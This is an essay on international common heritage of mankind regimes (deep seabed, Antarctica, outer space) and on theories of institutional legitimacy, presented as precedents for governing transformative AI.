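# Common heritage of mankind regimes as precedents for governing transformative AI

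## What common heritage of mankind means, and what makes a body legitimate

The common heritage of mankind ("humankind" in newer texts) is a principle of international law for places and resources outside any state's territory. Where it applies, no state owns the area or resource, states manage it jointly, and its use must benefit everyone. States have applied the principle to the Moon, to the minerals of the deep seabed and, since 2026, to the genetic resources of the high seas. They chose related but weaker phrases for Antarctica and outer space. States wrote all these rules in the name of mankind, but because mankind cannot sign a treaty or send a delegate, states also signed them and cast the votes.

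People who worry about transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change economies and the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did, have started reading the seabed and space treaties. A small number of companies in a few countries are building the most capable AI systems, and the effects would reach billions of people who have no say over those companies. The drafters of the treaties faced a comparable situation, in which a few rich states had, or expected soon to have, the machines to reach places that everyone else could reach only in theory. They had to settle who would decide, who would share in the proceeds and what to do about a powerful state that stayed out. Anyone who proposes an international body to govern AI for humanity has to settle the same questions, and these treaties are the main record of states' attempts to do so.

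### Who "mankind" is in law

The fullest statement of the principle is in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which applies it to the Area, the seabed and subsoil beyond national jurisdiction. Under Article 137 (*Principles Governing the Area*), all rights in the Area's resources "are vested in mankind as a whole", and the International Seabed Authority (ISA) acts on mankind's behalf.

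Some lawyers take this wording at face value. Egede and Charles (2021), in *Common Heritage of Mankind and the Deep Seabed Area beyond National Jurisdiction*, follow scholars who hold that the treaty made mankind, including future generations, a new subject of international law with rights alongside states. The German jurist Rüdiger Wolfrum had already rejected that reading in *The Principle of the Common Heritage of Mankind* (1983). He read Article 137 together with Article 157, which describes the Authority as the organisation through which the member states organise and control activities in the Area. In his view, states are the actors, and mankind is the object whose interests they must take into account.

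The voting rules support Wolfrum's view. As Egede and Charles themselves report, only the ISA's members (states and the European Union) take decisions, while campaign groups may attend and speak as observers. Still, "mankind" includes some peoples who have no state of their own to represent them, since Article 140 names peoples without full independence among the beneficiaries.

### Owned by no one, common to all, or common heritage

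International lawyers inherited two categories from Roman law for things outside private ownership. A *res nullius* belongs to no one and is open to taking, so whoever catches a wild animal owns it. Colonial powers extended the idea to land they chose to regard as ownerless. A *res communis* is common to all, so anyone may use it and nobody may own it. Justinian's *Institutes*, a sixth-century Roman law textbook, put the air, running water and the sea in this class. The freedom of the high seas rests on the idea of *res communis*.

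Common heritage differs from both, as the example of polymetallic nodules shows. These are lumps of metal-bearing rock on the deep ocean floor. If the floor were *res nullius*, a state could claim the area where they lie and shut everyone else out. If it were *res communis*, a state could not claim the floor but could keep every nodule it lifted, as a trawler keeps its fish, and owe nobody anything. Under common heritage, as UNCLOS applies it, a state cannot claim the floor either, and it gets title to nodules only by recovering them under the Authority's rules.

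That last step reverses an old presumption. Wolfrum explains that the earlier law of the sea let states do whatever no rule forbade, but under UNCLOS nobody may mine the Area without the Authority's permission. Developing countries pushed for the change because an equal right to mine was of little use to countries without mining ships.

### The elements and the disputes over them

Lists of the principle's elements vary, but five recur: non-appropriation (no state may claim sovereignty), joint management, benefit-sharing, peaceful use and preservation for future generations. Goonesekere (2023), in *International Treaty Negotiations and the Status of the 'Principle of the Common Heritage…'*, adds a duty to cooperate. Arvid Pardo, the Maltese ambassador whose 1967 speech at the United Nations made the idea famous, gave his own list and warned that it was incomplete. Christiansen, Currie and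 colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Contemporary Vision for the Global Seafloor*, found that states still had no agreed definition twenty-five years after UNCLOS came into force.

Non-appropriation is the least disputed part of the common heritage principle. States accepted it for the seabed from the start of the talks, and Wolfrum thought it changed little by itself, because a 1958 convention already ruled out claims of sovereignty over the high seas.

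States also agreed on the words "peaceful purposes" but disagreed about what they cover. Most developing countries and the Soviet Union wanted to ban all military activity on the deep seabed, arguing that military use inherently serves one nation rather than mankind. UNCLOS adopted a much narrower rule, which Wolfrum reads as forbidding only the aggressive acts that the UN Charter already prohibits.

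Joint management could mean that mankind owns the resource or only that it manages it. Elisabeth Mann Borgese, another pioneer of the idea, denied that anyone owned it. In a passage that Christiansen and colleagues reprint, she called common heritage "a concept of non-ownership", under which people and companies may hold rights to use and manage a resource but cannot own it. The principle also doesn't strictly need an international organisation. Wolfrum pointed out that individual states could have administered the seabed as agents of the international community, each answering for its own miners, so creating the ISA was a choice.

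The principle of preservation for future generations comes more from interpretation than from text. Articles 136 to 149 of UNCLOS require protection of the marine environment but never mention future generations. Lawyers infer their inclusion from the word "mankind" and especially from "heritage", which implies leaving something to inherit. How much must be left is unsettled. According to Egede and Charles, some read the principle as permitting careful mining and others as requiring a complete moratorium, and critics complain that the present rules focus far more on redistribution than on conservation.

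Benefit-sharing has caused the worst disputes because the term covers two different ideas. In the seabed talks, the industrial countries, above all the United States, accepted that miners should pay royalties and that part of the money should go to poor countries. But they regarded this as development aid, to which the recipients had no right. Developing countries argued that every state had an equal right in the seabed, so a state that could not mine was owed compensation for its unused share or, better, the technology and mine sites to take part itself. According to Wolfrum, a Belgian delegate said that freedom of the seas discriminates against poor states in practice by treating all states as formally equal, whereas common heritage has to discriminate formally against rich states because it aims at equality in practice. Wolfrum thought UNCLOS had confused the two ideas by reserving for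 developing countries advantages that a principle of equal participation should have given to every state without the technology.

### Whether the principle binds states that never signed

A treaty binds only the states that join it, while customary international law binds states generally. Custom consists of practices that states follow because they believe the law requires it. The United States has never ratified UNCLOS, so whether the common heritage principle limits what Americans may do on the seabed depends largely on whether it has become custom.

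In 1983 Wolfrum found enough agreement, in statements at the UN and even in the national laws of the would-be mining states, to treat the general principle of common heritage as customary law. He did not find agreement on specific duties. The Moon Agreement of 1979 uses the same phrase but leaves states free to decide how they will cooperate and share. He concluded that a state outside UNCLOS could mine so long as it found some way to benefit mankind, such as a joint venture or sharing revenue or information. He also argued that the sixty states whose ratifications would bring UNCLOS into force had no mandate to legislate for mankind.

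Later writers go further. Goonesekere argues that near-universal support for the High Seas Treaty, on top of UNCLOS, is strong evidence of customary law, and *Common Heritage of Mankind Beyond Treaty Provisions* concludes that courts may apply the principle whether or not the parties to a dispute have joined the treaties. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025) makes the most forceful case in *May the United States Unilaterally Conduct or Regulate Activities in the Area*, written after a mining company announced that it would seek American permits for the Area. In his view, the ban on mining outside the Authority's system is the core of the principle, which would be largely useless without it. He denies that the United States can claim the exemption for a "persistent objector", a state that has steadily opposed a rule since its formation. The United States voted for the UN's 1970 declaration of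 the principle, signed the 1994 Agreement that rewrote the mining rules to meet its objections, and signed the High Seas Treaty. He also argues that common heritage is a peremptory norm, one of the few rules from which no state may ever depart.

The growth of UNCLOS's membership has resolved much of Wolfrum's worry about representation. The treaty had 170 parties by April 2025, including every industrial state that had joined the United States in planning to mine outside it in the 1980s. However, the International Court of Justice has asked for participation that includes the states whose interests a rule specially affects, and the United States, the country best placed to mine, is still not a party. Opponents also object that a principle with no agreed content cannot impose definite obligations. Goonesekere observed in 2023 that no state had mined unilaterally, but this is weak evidence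 because nobody had mined commercially under the Authority either. The peremptory-norm argument is the weakest because it relies on an UNCLOS article that binds only the treaty's parties. The ban on claiming the seabed almost certainly binds all states. There is a good case that states outside UNCLOS are also barred from mining, but this remains contested, and there is little evidence of a customary duty to share money in any particular way.

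### Three phrases in order of strength

The preamble of *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) has the mildest wording. In it, twelve governments recognised that it is "in the interest of all mankind" for Antarctica to stay peaceful and out of international disputes. The phrase gives their reason for acting, but it gives no one any rights and does not cover resources.

"Province of all mankind" has a firmer place, in the first operative article of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. But it describes an activity, the exploration and use of space, which the treaty leaves to individual states, all free to take part on equal terms. The phrase doesn't establish a joint body or entitle anyone to a share of the proceeds.

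"Common heritage of mankind" describes a place and its resources. Once mankind has rights in them, somebody has to administer those rights, and a state that takes the resources for its own use has to answer to the other states. The extent of these obligations depends on the treaty. UNCLOS set up an authority with power over every mine in the international seabed, while the Moon Agreement left the equivalent arrangements for later.

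The strength of the phrase is also a poor guide to how tightly a treaty binds states. The Antarctic Treaty has the mildest phrase, yet its voting states meet regularly, adopt measures unanimously and may inspect any station on the continent at any time. The Outer Space Treaty has a stronger phrase but no comparable meetings.

| Regime | Non-appropriation | Joint management | Benefit-sharing | Peaceful use | Future generations |
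|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | In part: no new claims, old ones on hold | Yes, by states with a vote | Scientific results only | Yes | Not named |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Yes | No | A general aim, no mechanism | Full on the Moon and planets; in orbit, no weapons of mass destruction | Not named |
| Moon Agreement (1979) | Yes | Left for later | Yes, details left for later | Yes | Named |
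| UNCLOS (1982) and 1994 Agreement, for the Area | Yes | Yes, through the ISA | Yes, including money | Yes, in the narrow sense | Not named in the rules for the Area; environmental duties instead |
| High Seas Treaty (2023), for genetic resources | Yes | Limited: notification, no permit | Yes, including money | Yes | Named |

### The right to rule

Even when a treaty legally binds a state, people can dispute whether the body the treaty created deserves obedience. That is a dispute about legitimacy. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, distinguishes two senses of the word. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and imposing consequences for breaking them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe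 it has this right. People and states can be wrong about whether an institution has the right to rule, so it can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. Buchanan and Keohane observe that arguments over whether the World Trade Organization is legitimate are about its right to rule, not its popularity.

Legitimacy in either sense differs from usefulness. A state that obeys a rule only because the rule suits it has not acknowledged any authority. If it accepts a body as legitimate, it has a reason to comply even with rules it would have written differently. This matters to an institution that has no police, because a state's support may then survive a change in its interests.

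Political scientists, following Fritz Scharpf, often distinguish input legitimacy, which depends on who takes part in decisions and how fairly, from output legitimacy, which depends on what the body delivers to the people it governs. The two can conflict. An assembly in which every state votes may agree on very little, while a small group of capable states may run something well for people it never consulted.

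Buchanan and Keohane propose a standard that draws on both, after rejecting three simpler ones. The first is state consent, the usual basis of a treaty. Many governments abuse their own citizens and do not represent them, so their consent cannot make an institution legitimate. The second, consent by democratic states only, is better, but a weak democracy often has no practical choice but to join a major institution, and democratic governments tend to neglect foreigners. The third, worldwide democracy, would need a shared public and institutions that do not exist.

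Their alternative, the Complex Standard, starts from the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights. They treat this consent as a strong presumption, but a few such states may stay out without making the institution illegitimate. The standard then adds three substantive tests. First, the institution must not persist in violating basic human rights. Second, it must provide benefits that states could not get otherwise, and its claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better. Third, its conduct must broadly match its own procedures and declared goals. The UN's Oil-for-Food programme in Iraq failed this third test when companies paid kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's government and UN bodies neglected their own accountability rules. An institution need not pass each test perfectly, but the more fully it does, the stronger its claim.

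The last part of the standard requires that outsiders be able to find out what the institution does, and to challenge both its goals and the choice of people to whom it answers. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the World Bank, which was highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. Openness also helps because outsiders can rarely measure benefit or integrity directly, but can at least see whether an institution hands over the evidence. Buchanan and Keohane liken an institution that withholds it to a used-car seller who will not let a mechanic look at the car.

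By this standard, a body that acts for mankind would need more than signatures from nearly every government to be legitimate, but it could still be legitimate if one democracy refused consent. The special weight on democratic consent fits poorly with common heritage, because the principle's main supporters were developing countries, many of them not democracies at the time. Buchanan and Keohane recognise that democratic states tend to be richer, and that accountability to them alone could work against the world's poorest people. They rely on outside organisations, such as campaign groups and researchers, to press the interests that governments leave out.

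A right to rule can't be observed directly, but four kinds of government behaviour provide evidence for comparing the treaties: ratification, compliance, open challenge and exit. A landlocked state with no space programme gives up very little by ratifying, so whether the states able to exploit a resource have joined matters more than the total number of members. Compliance is most informative when a state has something to gain by cheating. Open challenge, in which a state denies a body's authority rather than disputing one decision, is stronger evidence, though it comes mostly from states powerful enough to risk it. The absence of withdrawals is less informative for Antarctica than for the seabed, because UNCLOS lets a party withdraw, whereas the United Nations' text of the Antarctic Treaty has no general withdrawal clause and provides for departure only when an amendment fails to win ratification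 in time.

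## Antarctica: rule by the states that do research there

The Antarctic Treaty is the oldest of these regimes and the only one in which a state that joins later has to earn its vote by doing scientific research. Of its 58 parties, only 29, called Consultative Parties, make decisions. Twelve of these wrote the treaty in 1959, and the existing Consultative Parties later admitted the other seventeen. Although no outside body chose them, these states have governed Antarctica for 65 years, in what they describe as the interest of all mankind.

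### Setting the sovereignty dispute aside

By the 1950s seven states had claimed parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. The claims cover about 85 percent of the continent, and those of Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom partly overlap (Hayashi, 1986, *The Antarctica Question in the United Nations*). The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims, but each maintained that it had grounds for one, and some other states recognised none of the claims. After the Second World War these disputes obstructed research and occasionally threatened to escalate.

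Tensions eased during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research programme for which the seven claimants agreed to cooperate in Antarctica with Belgium, Japan, South Africa, the Soviet Union and the United States. The same twelve governments made the arrangement permanent by signing the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959. The treaty came into force in June 1961 and covers everything south of 60° south. In the middle of the Cold War, the two superpowers accepted a ban there on military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests and nuclear explosions.

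Article IV made this possible by preserving every state's legal position on territorial claims. Under the text published by the United Nations, joining the treaty does not require a state to give up its own claim or recognize another's. No activity in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. If Chile runs a station on land that Britain also claims, the station does not strengthen Chile's claim, and Britain does not weaken its own by failing to object. Under Article VIII, inspectors and exchanged scientists in Antarctica are subject only to their own country's jurisdiction.

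None of this settled who owns Antarctica. Hayashi reports that the claimants generally reserve the right to declare exclusive economic zones off the coasts they claim. A coastal state controls fishing and minerals in such a zone. Some non-claimants think declaring one would enlarge a claim, which Article IV forbids.

### How a state gains a vote

Any UN member can join the treaty and attend its annual meeting, but joining doesn't give it a part in the meeting's decisions. To get a vote, a state must meet three further conditions, which Ferrada (2026) sets out in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*. Article IX requires it to show "substantial scientific research activity" in Antarctica. Since 1998, it has also had to join the treaty's environmental protocol. All the states that already have a vote, called Consultative Parties, must also accept it.

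The treaty gives two examples of substantial research, a scientific station and an expedition, but sets no threshold. Poland joined in 1961, the first state to do so after the original twelve, but did not get a vote until 1977. Walton (2016), in *Achieving Consultative Party Status*, recounts the argument over Poland's application. Some governments thought that a station or an expedition brought an automatic right to vote. Others wanted discretion to refuse, and they won. In 1990, when the Netherlands applied, the voting states agreed that a station or national expedition was no longer necessary and that research done jointly with other countries would count. They also several times asked the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research, which coordinates research on the continent, for an independent opinion on the quality of applicants' science. The committee refused because it thought the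 task too political.

The original twelve states hold their seats permanently, but the others have a right to theirs only while they carry out substantial research (Pannatier, 2017, *Acquisition of consultative status under the Antarctic Treaty*).

In recent years admission has depended heavily on politics. At the 2026 meeting in Hiroshima the voting states considered Canada, Belarus and Türkiye and admitted none of them. Belarus had first applied in 2019 and Canada in 2021. According to the Daily Maverick (2026), a South African newspaper, Ukraine blocked Belarus, which had supported Russia's invasion, and China and Russia blocked Canada. Russia's stated objection was that Canada had no dedicated Antarctic infrastructure or fully developed national programme, which is hard to reconcile with the 1990 decision on the Netherlands. Belarus also had real scientific weaknesses, including little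 cooperation with any country but Russia. Türkiye was not admitted despite strong support. Ferrada argues that the legal criteria remain intact, but that the need for consensus lets governments apply them politically.

### How a paper becomes a binding rule

A rule usually starts as a working paper that a government submits before the annual Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting. Papers on environmental matters go to the Committee for Environmental Protection, which advises the meeting. The meeting then discusses the proposal and can adopt a text if no Consultative Party formally objects.

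Since 1995 such texts have taken three forms. A Decision concerns the meeting's own organisation, and a Resolution urges governments to act but does not oblige them to. Only a Measure can bind, and Article IX requires every Consultative Party entitled to attend the meeting to approve it first through its own national procedures. One government can therefore block a binding rule by objecting at the meeting or by not approving the Measure afterwards.

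Governments have often left recommendations unapproved. *Operation of the Antarctic Treaty System*, a chapter of the US State Department's handbook on the treaty, reproduces a 2001 resolution in which the Consultative Parties noted that no recommendation adopted after their 1981 meeting had yet been approved by all the states concerned. Management plans for protected sites take effect faster, by tacit approval, under which a government's silence counts as agreement.

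### Malaysia's challenge at the United Nations

In September 1982 Mahathir bin Mohamad, the prime minister of Malaysia, told the UN General Assembly that it should turn to Antarctica now that it had finished negotiating the law of the sea. He said the continent belonged to the international community, and that either the UN should administer it or the present occupants should hold it as trustees for the nations of the world. India had proposed a UN discussion of Antarctica twice in the 1950s and withdrawn the proposal both times. Malaysia persisted, and in 1983, with Antigua and Barbuda, it got the "Question of Antarctica" onto the Assembly's agenda.

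The Christian Science Monitor's *United Nations turns the heat on Antarctica's 16-nation 'club'* reported in the autumn of 1983 that Malaysia and most developing countries were not demanding common heritage status for Antarctica, but several delegations urged it in the debate that November. Zambia thought it "only logical" once the world had rejected colonialism, since the territorial claims rested on discovery and occupation, like those of the old empires. The debate lasted nine hours, according to Beck, a scholar at Kingston Polytechnic, and ended in a unanimous request for a study by the Secretary-General.

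Malaysia made its case most fully a year later, in a speech recorded in the UN General Assembly's *Verbatim Record of the Fiftieth Meeting* (1984). Its delegate, Zain, accepted that the treaty had kept the peace, promoted science and, with some qualifications, protected the environment, and he was willing to hear the argument that experts should decide about science. But he asked who had given the Consultative Parties their exclusive right to decide, and why they answered to nobody else. They were then negotiating rules for mining, and some said they were doing so as trustees for mankind. Zain replied that "trustees cannot be self-appointed" and should have no material interest in the property they manage. He also pointed out that the UN had about 82 members when the twelve wrote the treaty and nearly twice as many by 1984, and the newer members had had no say in it.

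Antigua and Barbuda proposed a compromise that would have kept the treaty but created an authority under it, made up of the existing voting states and representatives of every region of the world. The authority would have taxed fishing and, eventually, mining, and spent the money on the Antarctic environment and on development. Antigua also demanded the expulsion of South Africa, which was then under apartheid and was one of the twelve states with a permanent vote.

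The Consultative Parties answered that the treaty was open to any state, that it worked, and that revising or replacing it was dangerous. They argued that Article IV had set aside the question of sovereignty indefinitely, and that without it the claimants could reassert their claims. Hayashi, who was legal counsellor at Japan's UN mission and so belonged to one side of the dispute, considered the complaint about exclusivity groundless as to membership but conceded that the attack on voting had more substance. Malaysia had never denied that any state could join. It objected that joining alone brought no power, and that few countries could afford the research that did. The warning about Article IV was much harder to answer, because nobody could say how the seven claimants would behave without it.

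The Consultative Parties also admitted more states, growing from 14 voting members at the start of 1983 to 26 by the end of 1990. The newcomers included Brazil, India, China, Uruguay, Peru and Ecuador. Much of this growth would probably have happened anyway as more countries took up polar research, but it somewhat weakened the campaign. India gained its vote in September 1983. The following year, while chairing the non-aligned movement, it joined Argentina in opposing Malaysia's plan for a special UN committee on Antarctica, and the movement did not endorse the plan.

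Agreement at the UN broke down in 1985, when the critics began putting resolutions to the vote and most treaty parties refused to take part. The dispute over minerals had given the critics' campaign much of its urgency. In 1989, one speaker in the General Assembly complained that the debates had produced plenty of information about Antarctica but much less agreement.

### From mining rules to a mining ban

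The 1959 treaty has no rules on minerals. The Consultative Parties began negotiating some in June 1982, a few months before Mahathir's speech. They excluded the treaty's non-voting parties from the first rounds, then admitted them as observers. After six years and twelve sessions they agreed on the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* (CRAMRA). Its preamble cited both the interest of all mankind and the "special responsibility" of the Consultative Parties. CRAMRA would have allowed mining under strict control. A commission would have had to agree by consensus before an area could open to exploration. A smaller committee for that area, with a seat for any state that claimed it, would then have supervised the miners.

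Because those committees needed the claimants, CRAMRA could not come into force unless every claimant ratified it. In May 1989 Bob Hawke, the Australian prime minister, announced that his country would not sign, and France soon took the same position. Either refusal alone would have stopped CRAMRA. Two oil spills earlier that year, from the *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska and from an Argentine supply ship off the Antarctic Peninsula, had turned public opinion against mining in cold seas. Some Australian ministers also disliked a convention that might let foreigners mine land Australia claimed. Australia and France then proposed banning mining altogether.

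Governments negotiated the replacement, the Protocol on Environmental Protection, between November 1990 and October 1991 and signed it in Madrid. It came into force in January 1998. The Madrid Protocol makes Antarctica a "natural reserve, devoted to peace and science" and prohibits all activities related to mineral resources except scientific research (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2013).

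The mining ban has no end date, although it is commonly thought to expire in 2048. In January of that year, fifty years after the Protocol came into force, the procedure for amending it changes. Until then, any amendment needs the agreement of all the Consultative Parties. After that, any one of them can call a review conference, which can adopt an amendment by a majority of the parties, provided that the majority includes three-quarters of the 26 states that had a vote in 1991. The amendment takes effect only if three-quarters of the current Consultative Parties ratify it, including all 26 of those states, so each of them, including Australia, China, France, Russia and the United States, keeps a veto over lifting the ban. An amendment lifting the ban would also have to contain binding rules for deciding whether mining was acceptable and on what conditions.

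The ban's weak point is a right of exit, which the United States insisted on before it would agree to the ban. If a review conference adopts an amendment to allow mining and the amendment has not come into force within three years, any party may give notice and leave the Protocol two years later. A state could not lawfully escape the ban this way before about 2053, and it would first need a majority at the conference to support the amendment. OSW's *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), from a Polish government-funded think tank, suggests that China may become interested in minerals after 2048. China could call a conference by itself, but it would need the support of other states to lift the ban.

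Malaysia's strongest complaint, as its delegate had put it, was about who would share in the proceeds of mining. The Protocol removed the issue by banning mining, which Malaysia had not asked for. The General Assembly kept debating Antarctica, but less and less often. It returned to consensus in 1994 and adopted its last resolution on the subject in 2005. *The development of Malaysia's position on Antarctica* (Tepper and Haward, 2005) traces how Malaysia moved from challenging the system to working with it, for both domestic and international reasons. Mahathir, who had started the campaign, eventually recommended that Malaysia join the treaty. It did so in 2011, but still has no vote.

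### What the voters have agreed since

The fullest account of what the Consultative Parties do with their power is *Decisions at the end of the world* (van Elteren, November 2026). Van Elteren collected all 793 numbered texts that the meetings adopted from 1961 to 2025, along with 6,368 papers submitted to them. He had a language model read the meeting reports section by section and answer set questions about which paper led to which text, with quotations as evidence. A second AI system read the adopted texts to find out which earlier rules each one changed. He distinguished rules that merely cite an older rule from those that amend, replace or retire one.

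The rulebook looks like a single body of law when judged by citations, which connect 724 of its 793 texts. If only actual changes count as links, it splits into separate groups. The largest has 330 texts, or 224 when van Elteren leaves out the occasional mass removals of obsolete rules. Most revisions concern protected sites, whose management plans come up for review at least every five years.

The binding rules have also narrowed to particular sites. Of the 279 Measures adopted since 1995, 97 percent concern such sites, as does every Measure since 2015. Van Elteren found no case in which the voting states turned a Resolution into a Measure, so they have not used Resolutions as a first step towards binding law. No independent human reviewer has measured how accurate the models' reading of the texts was, although a separate method with fixed rules recovered 92 percent of the same links between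 them. The finding about Measures should be more reliable than the details of the network, because it starts from the Treaty Secretariat's list.

The Protocol's liability annex suggests why binding rules on wider subjects are scarce. The Consultative Parties adopted it in 2005 to make operators pay when they fail to respond to an environmental emergency they have caused. Every state that had a vote at that meeting must approve the annex before it takes effect, and more than twenty years later it is still not in force. In Hiroshima in 2026, Japan urged the remaining governments to approve it.

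Van Elteren leaves open whether this narrowing is a sign of weakness. The voters may have retreated to routine upkeep, or well-defined sites with scheduled reviews may be what keeps rival governments working together. His data can't distinguish the two explanations, because they record which rules were adopted but not how ambitious those rules were. They also miss much of the disagreement. The reports record a collective failure to agree for only 2.6 percent of working papers, but they omit proposals that governments never submitted, perhaps because they expected a veto.

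Governments did propose listing the emperor penguin as a specially protected species at the Hiroshima meeting in May 2026. The International Union for Conservation of Nature had declared the bird endangered a month earlier, as the sea ice on which it breeds breaks up sooner each year. An "overwhelming majority" of the parties supported the listing, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Host Country Communiqué* (2026), but opposition from China and Russia blocked it. The meeting's chair told reporters that China "strongly opposed" the listing as premature and that Russia sided with China, according to GMA News' *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins*.

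Listing the penguin would have allowed tighter limits on the ships and tourists that add to the pressure on the birds. Almost 120,000 tourists visited Antarctica in the 2024–25 season. The listing would not have stopped the ice loss, because Antarctic rules do not govern the world's carbon emissions. The parties agreed only to treat the penguin as a priority and keep monitoring it. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, pointed out that willing states can still share data and design protected areas without the objectors' consent.

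At the same meeting, the Consultative Parties created two new protected areas and revised the management plans of thirteen others, which fits van Elteren's pattern closely. Deadlock is worse in the body that manages Antarctic marine life, which also works by consensus. Heath (2026) reports in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* that in 2026 this body failed for the tenth year running to create a new marine reserve.

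### Whether the club can act for mankind

The case for the club rests mainly on its results. It has kept a disputed continent free of war and weapons since 1961, as even its fiercest critics at the UN admitted. Its members include the states most able to do harm there, so its rules bind the states that most need restraining. The mining ban likewise binds the countries with the money and technology to mine, and every other country benefits without paying anything. Members also keep inspecting each other's stations when relations between them are poor. In January 2026 American inspectors visited stations belonging to Australia, China, India and Russia, and the parties welcomed their report. The club is also less exclusive than it was. When the treaty had 54 parties, the voting states had 55 percent of the world's population, according to the Antarctican Society's *Membership growth in the Antarctic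 Treaty*.

That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a government in Beijing or Washington answers at most to its own citizens and has no mandate from people in Nigeria or Indonesia. Requiring states to prove their interest through research also tests their wealth as much as their commitment. A low-lying country that Antarctic meltwater could flood has as much at stake as any country with a research station, but being at risk doesn't give it a vote. States without votes also have a narrower part in setting the agenda. *Attention shapes collective decisions for the Antarctic global commons* (van Elteren, Lippert and colleagues, 2026) compared the subjects of 6,573 meeting papers and found that the non-voting parties concentrated on science and procedure, and that none specialised in tourism or resources, the subjects in which money is at stake.

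Accountability to outsiders, which Buchanan and Keohane treat as essential to a right to rule, is also weak. The parties negotiate in closed meetings. Walters (2026) reports in *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* that, after pressure from Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea, the minutes of the Hiroshima meeting appeared within about a month, possibly the fastest release yet. But the parties agreed on no new rules to open the meetings to scrutiny. Releasing minutes quickly helps outsiders learn what happened but doesn't give them a way to challenge it.

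Defenders of consensus can reply that it protects minorities and keeps the great powers involved. Russia and Ukraine both still take part, and their exchanges about the war did not stop the work of the Hiroshima meeting. That is an achievement, but consensus protects only minorities that have a vote. It is also far better at preserving existing rules than at making new ones. This suited everyone who wanted Antarctica left alone when the mining ban was agreed in 1991, because a single state can now keep the ban in place. But as the climate warms and tourism grows, protecting the continent increasingly requires new rules, which a single state can also block.

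Malaysia's decision to join may show that the critics came to accept the treaty parties' authority, or equally that, once mining was banned, the argument was no longer worth the diplomatic effort. The voting parties have never had to divide anything valuable with the rest of the world, so the treaty's record is good evidence that a self-selected group can keep a place peaceful but very poor evidence that it would share the proceeds fairly. If the parties lifted the ban, they would be trustees with a material interest in the property, and Zain's 1984 objection would apply in full.

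## The Outer Space Treaty of 1967

The Outer Space Treaty took several of its rules from the Antarctic Treaty, but not the annual meetings or the votes reserved for a few states. It covers all of outer space, including the Moon and the planets, and 118 states have joined it, among them every major space power. The United States and the Soviet Union had negotiated the Antarctic Treaty with ten other governments, but for outer space they went through the United Nations, where a committee of 28 states drafted the text and the General Assembly voted on it.

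### A treaty in seven months

President Lyndon Johnson proposed the treaty on 7 May 1966. A Soviet probe had made the first soft landing on the Moon a few months earlier, and American officials feared that people would land there before a binding rule barred their governments from claiming it. Both superpowers submitted drafts on 16 June. The General Assembly unanimously approved the text on 19 December, and the treaty was signed in January 1967.

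According to Buono's *The Province of All Mankind* (2025), the Americans wanted to rule out territorial claims and to show that they could still reach agreements with Moscow during the Vietnam War. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, also thought that concluding the treaty quickly would help keep communications satellites out of it. The Soviet Union wanted the rules to cover all of space rather than only the Moon and planets, and the Americans soon agreed because this did not interfere with their plans.

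Two other demands stalled the talks in August. The United States wanted access at all times to any installation on the Moon, while the Soviet Union would allow only reciprocal visits. The Soviet Union wanted any country that hosted one state's satellite-tracking station to offer the same terms to every other party, because it feared that countries friendly to the United States would shut it out. Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, which all had tracking agreements with the United States, objected. Rusk warned that on those terms the two superpowers might be the only states to sign. The Soviet Union dropped its demand on tracking stations, and the United States accepted that visits to Moon bases would be reciprocal and require advance notice.

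The negotiators could move quickly because much of the work was already done. UN resolutions of 1961 and 1963 had rejected sovereign claims in space and nuclear weapons in orbit, and Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, recalled that the two sides were already in 80 percent agreement when they began. If serious talks began in 1962, as the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* suggests, the treaty took about five years.

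Although the vote was unanimous, few states had shaped the text. *The exclusive making of space law* (van Eijk, 2025) shows from diplomatic archives that the United States and the Soviet Union had largely chosen the members of the drafting body, the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS). COPUOS worked by consensus, meaning the chair asked whether anyone objected, so an absent state could not block a decision. In June 1966 the two superpowers privately agreed to open the main negotiating session in Geneva three weeks later, which left small delegations little time to prepare. A few years earlier, Chad's ambassador in Washington was also representing his country on COPUOS, both its subcommittees and a General Assembly committee.

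Developing countries changed the treaty. The promise that space activities would benefit all countries was originally in the preamble, but Brazil got it moved into Article I, where it had legal force. An Egyptian-led proposal that space powers provide facilities to other states failed, as did India's attempt to ban conventional weapons in space. President William Tubman of Liberia wanted to stop space exploration for up to ten years because he thought human knowledge had outrun human understanding.

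### What the articles require

The Outer Space Treaty has seventeen short articles. Article I calls the exploration and use of space the "province of all mankind" and requires states to carry them out for the benefit of all countries. It does not define benefit, which could mean money, technology or only data. It also gives every state the freedom to explore space, though this freedom is most valuable to states that have rockets.

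Article II, the non-appropriation rule, bars countries from acquiring territory in space through use or occupation as well as through formal claims. The flag that American astronauts planted on the Moon in 1969 therefore gave the United States no title to the ground beneath it. Whether a company may own minerals it removes from the Moon is still disputed.

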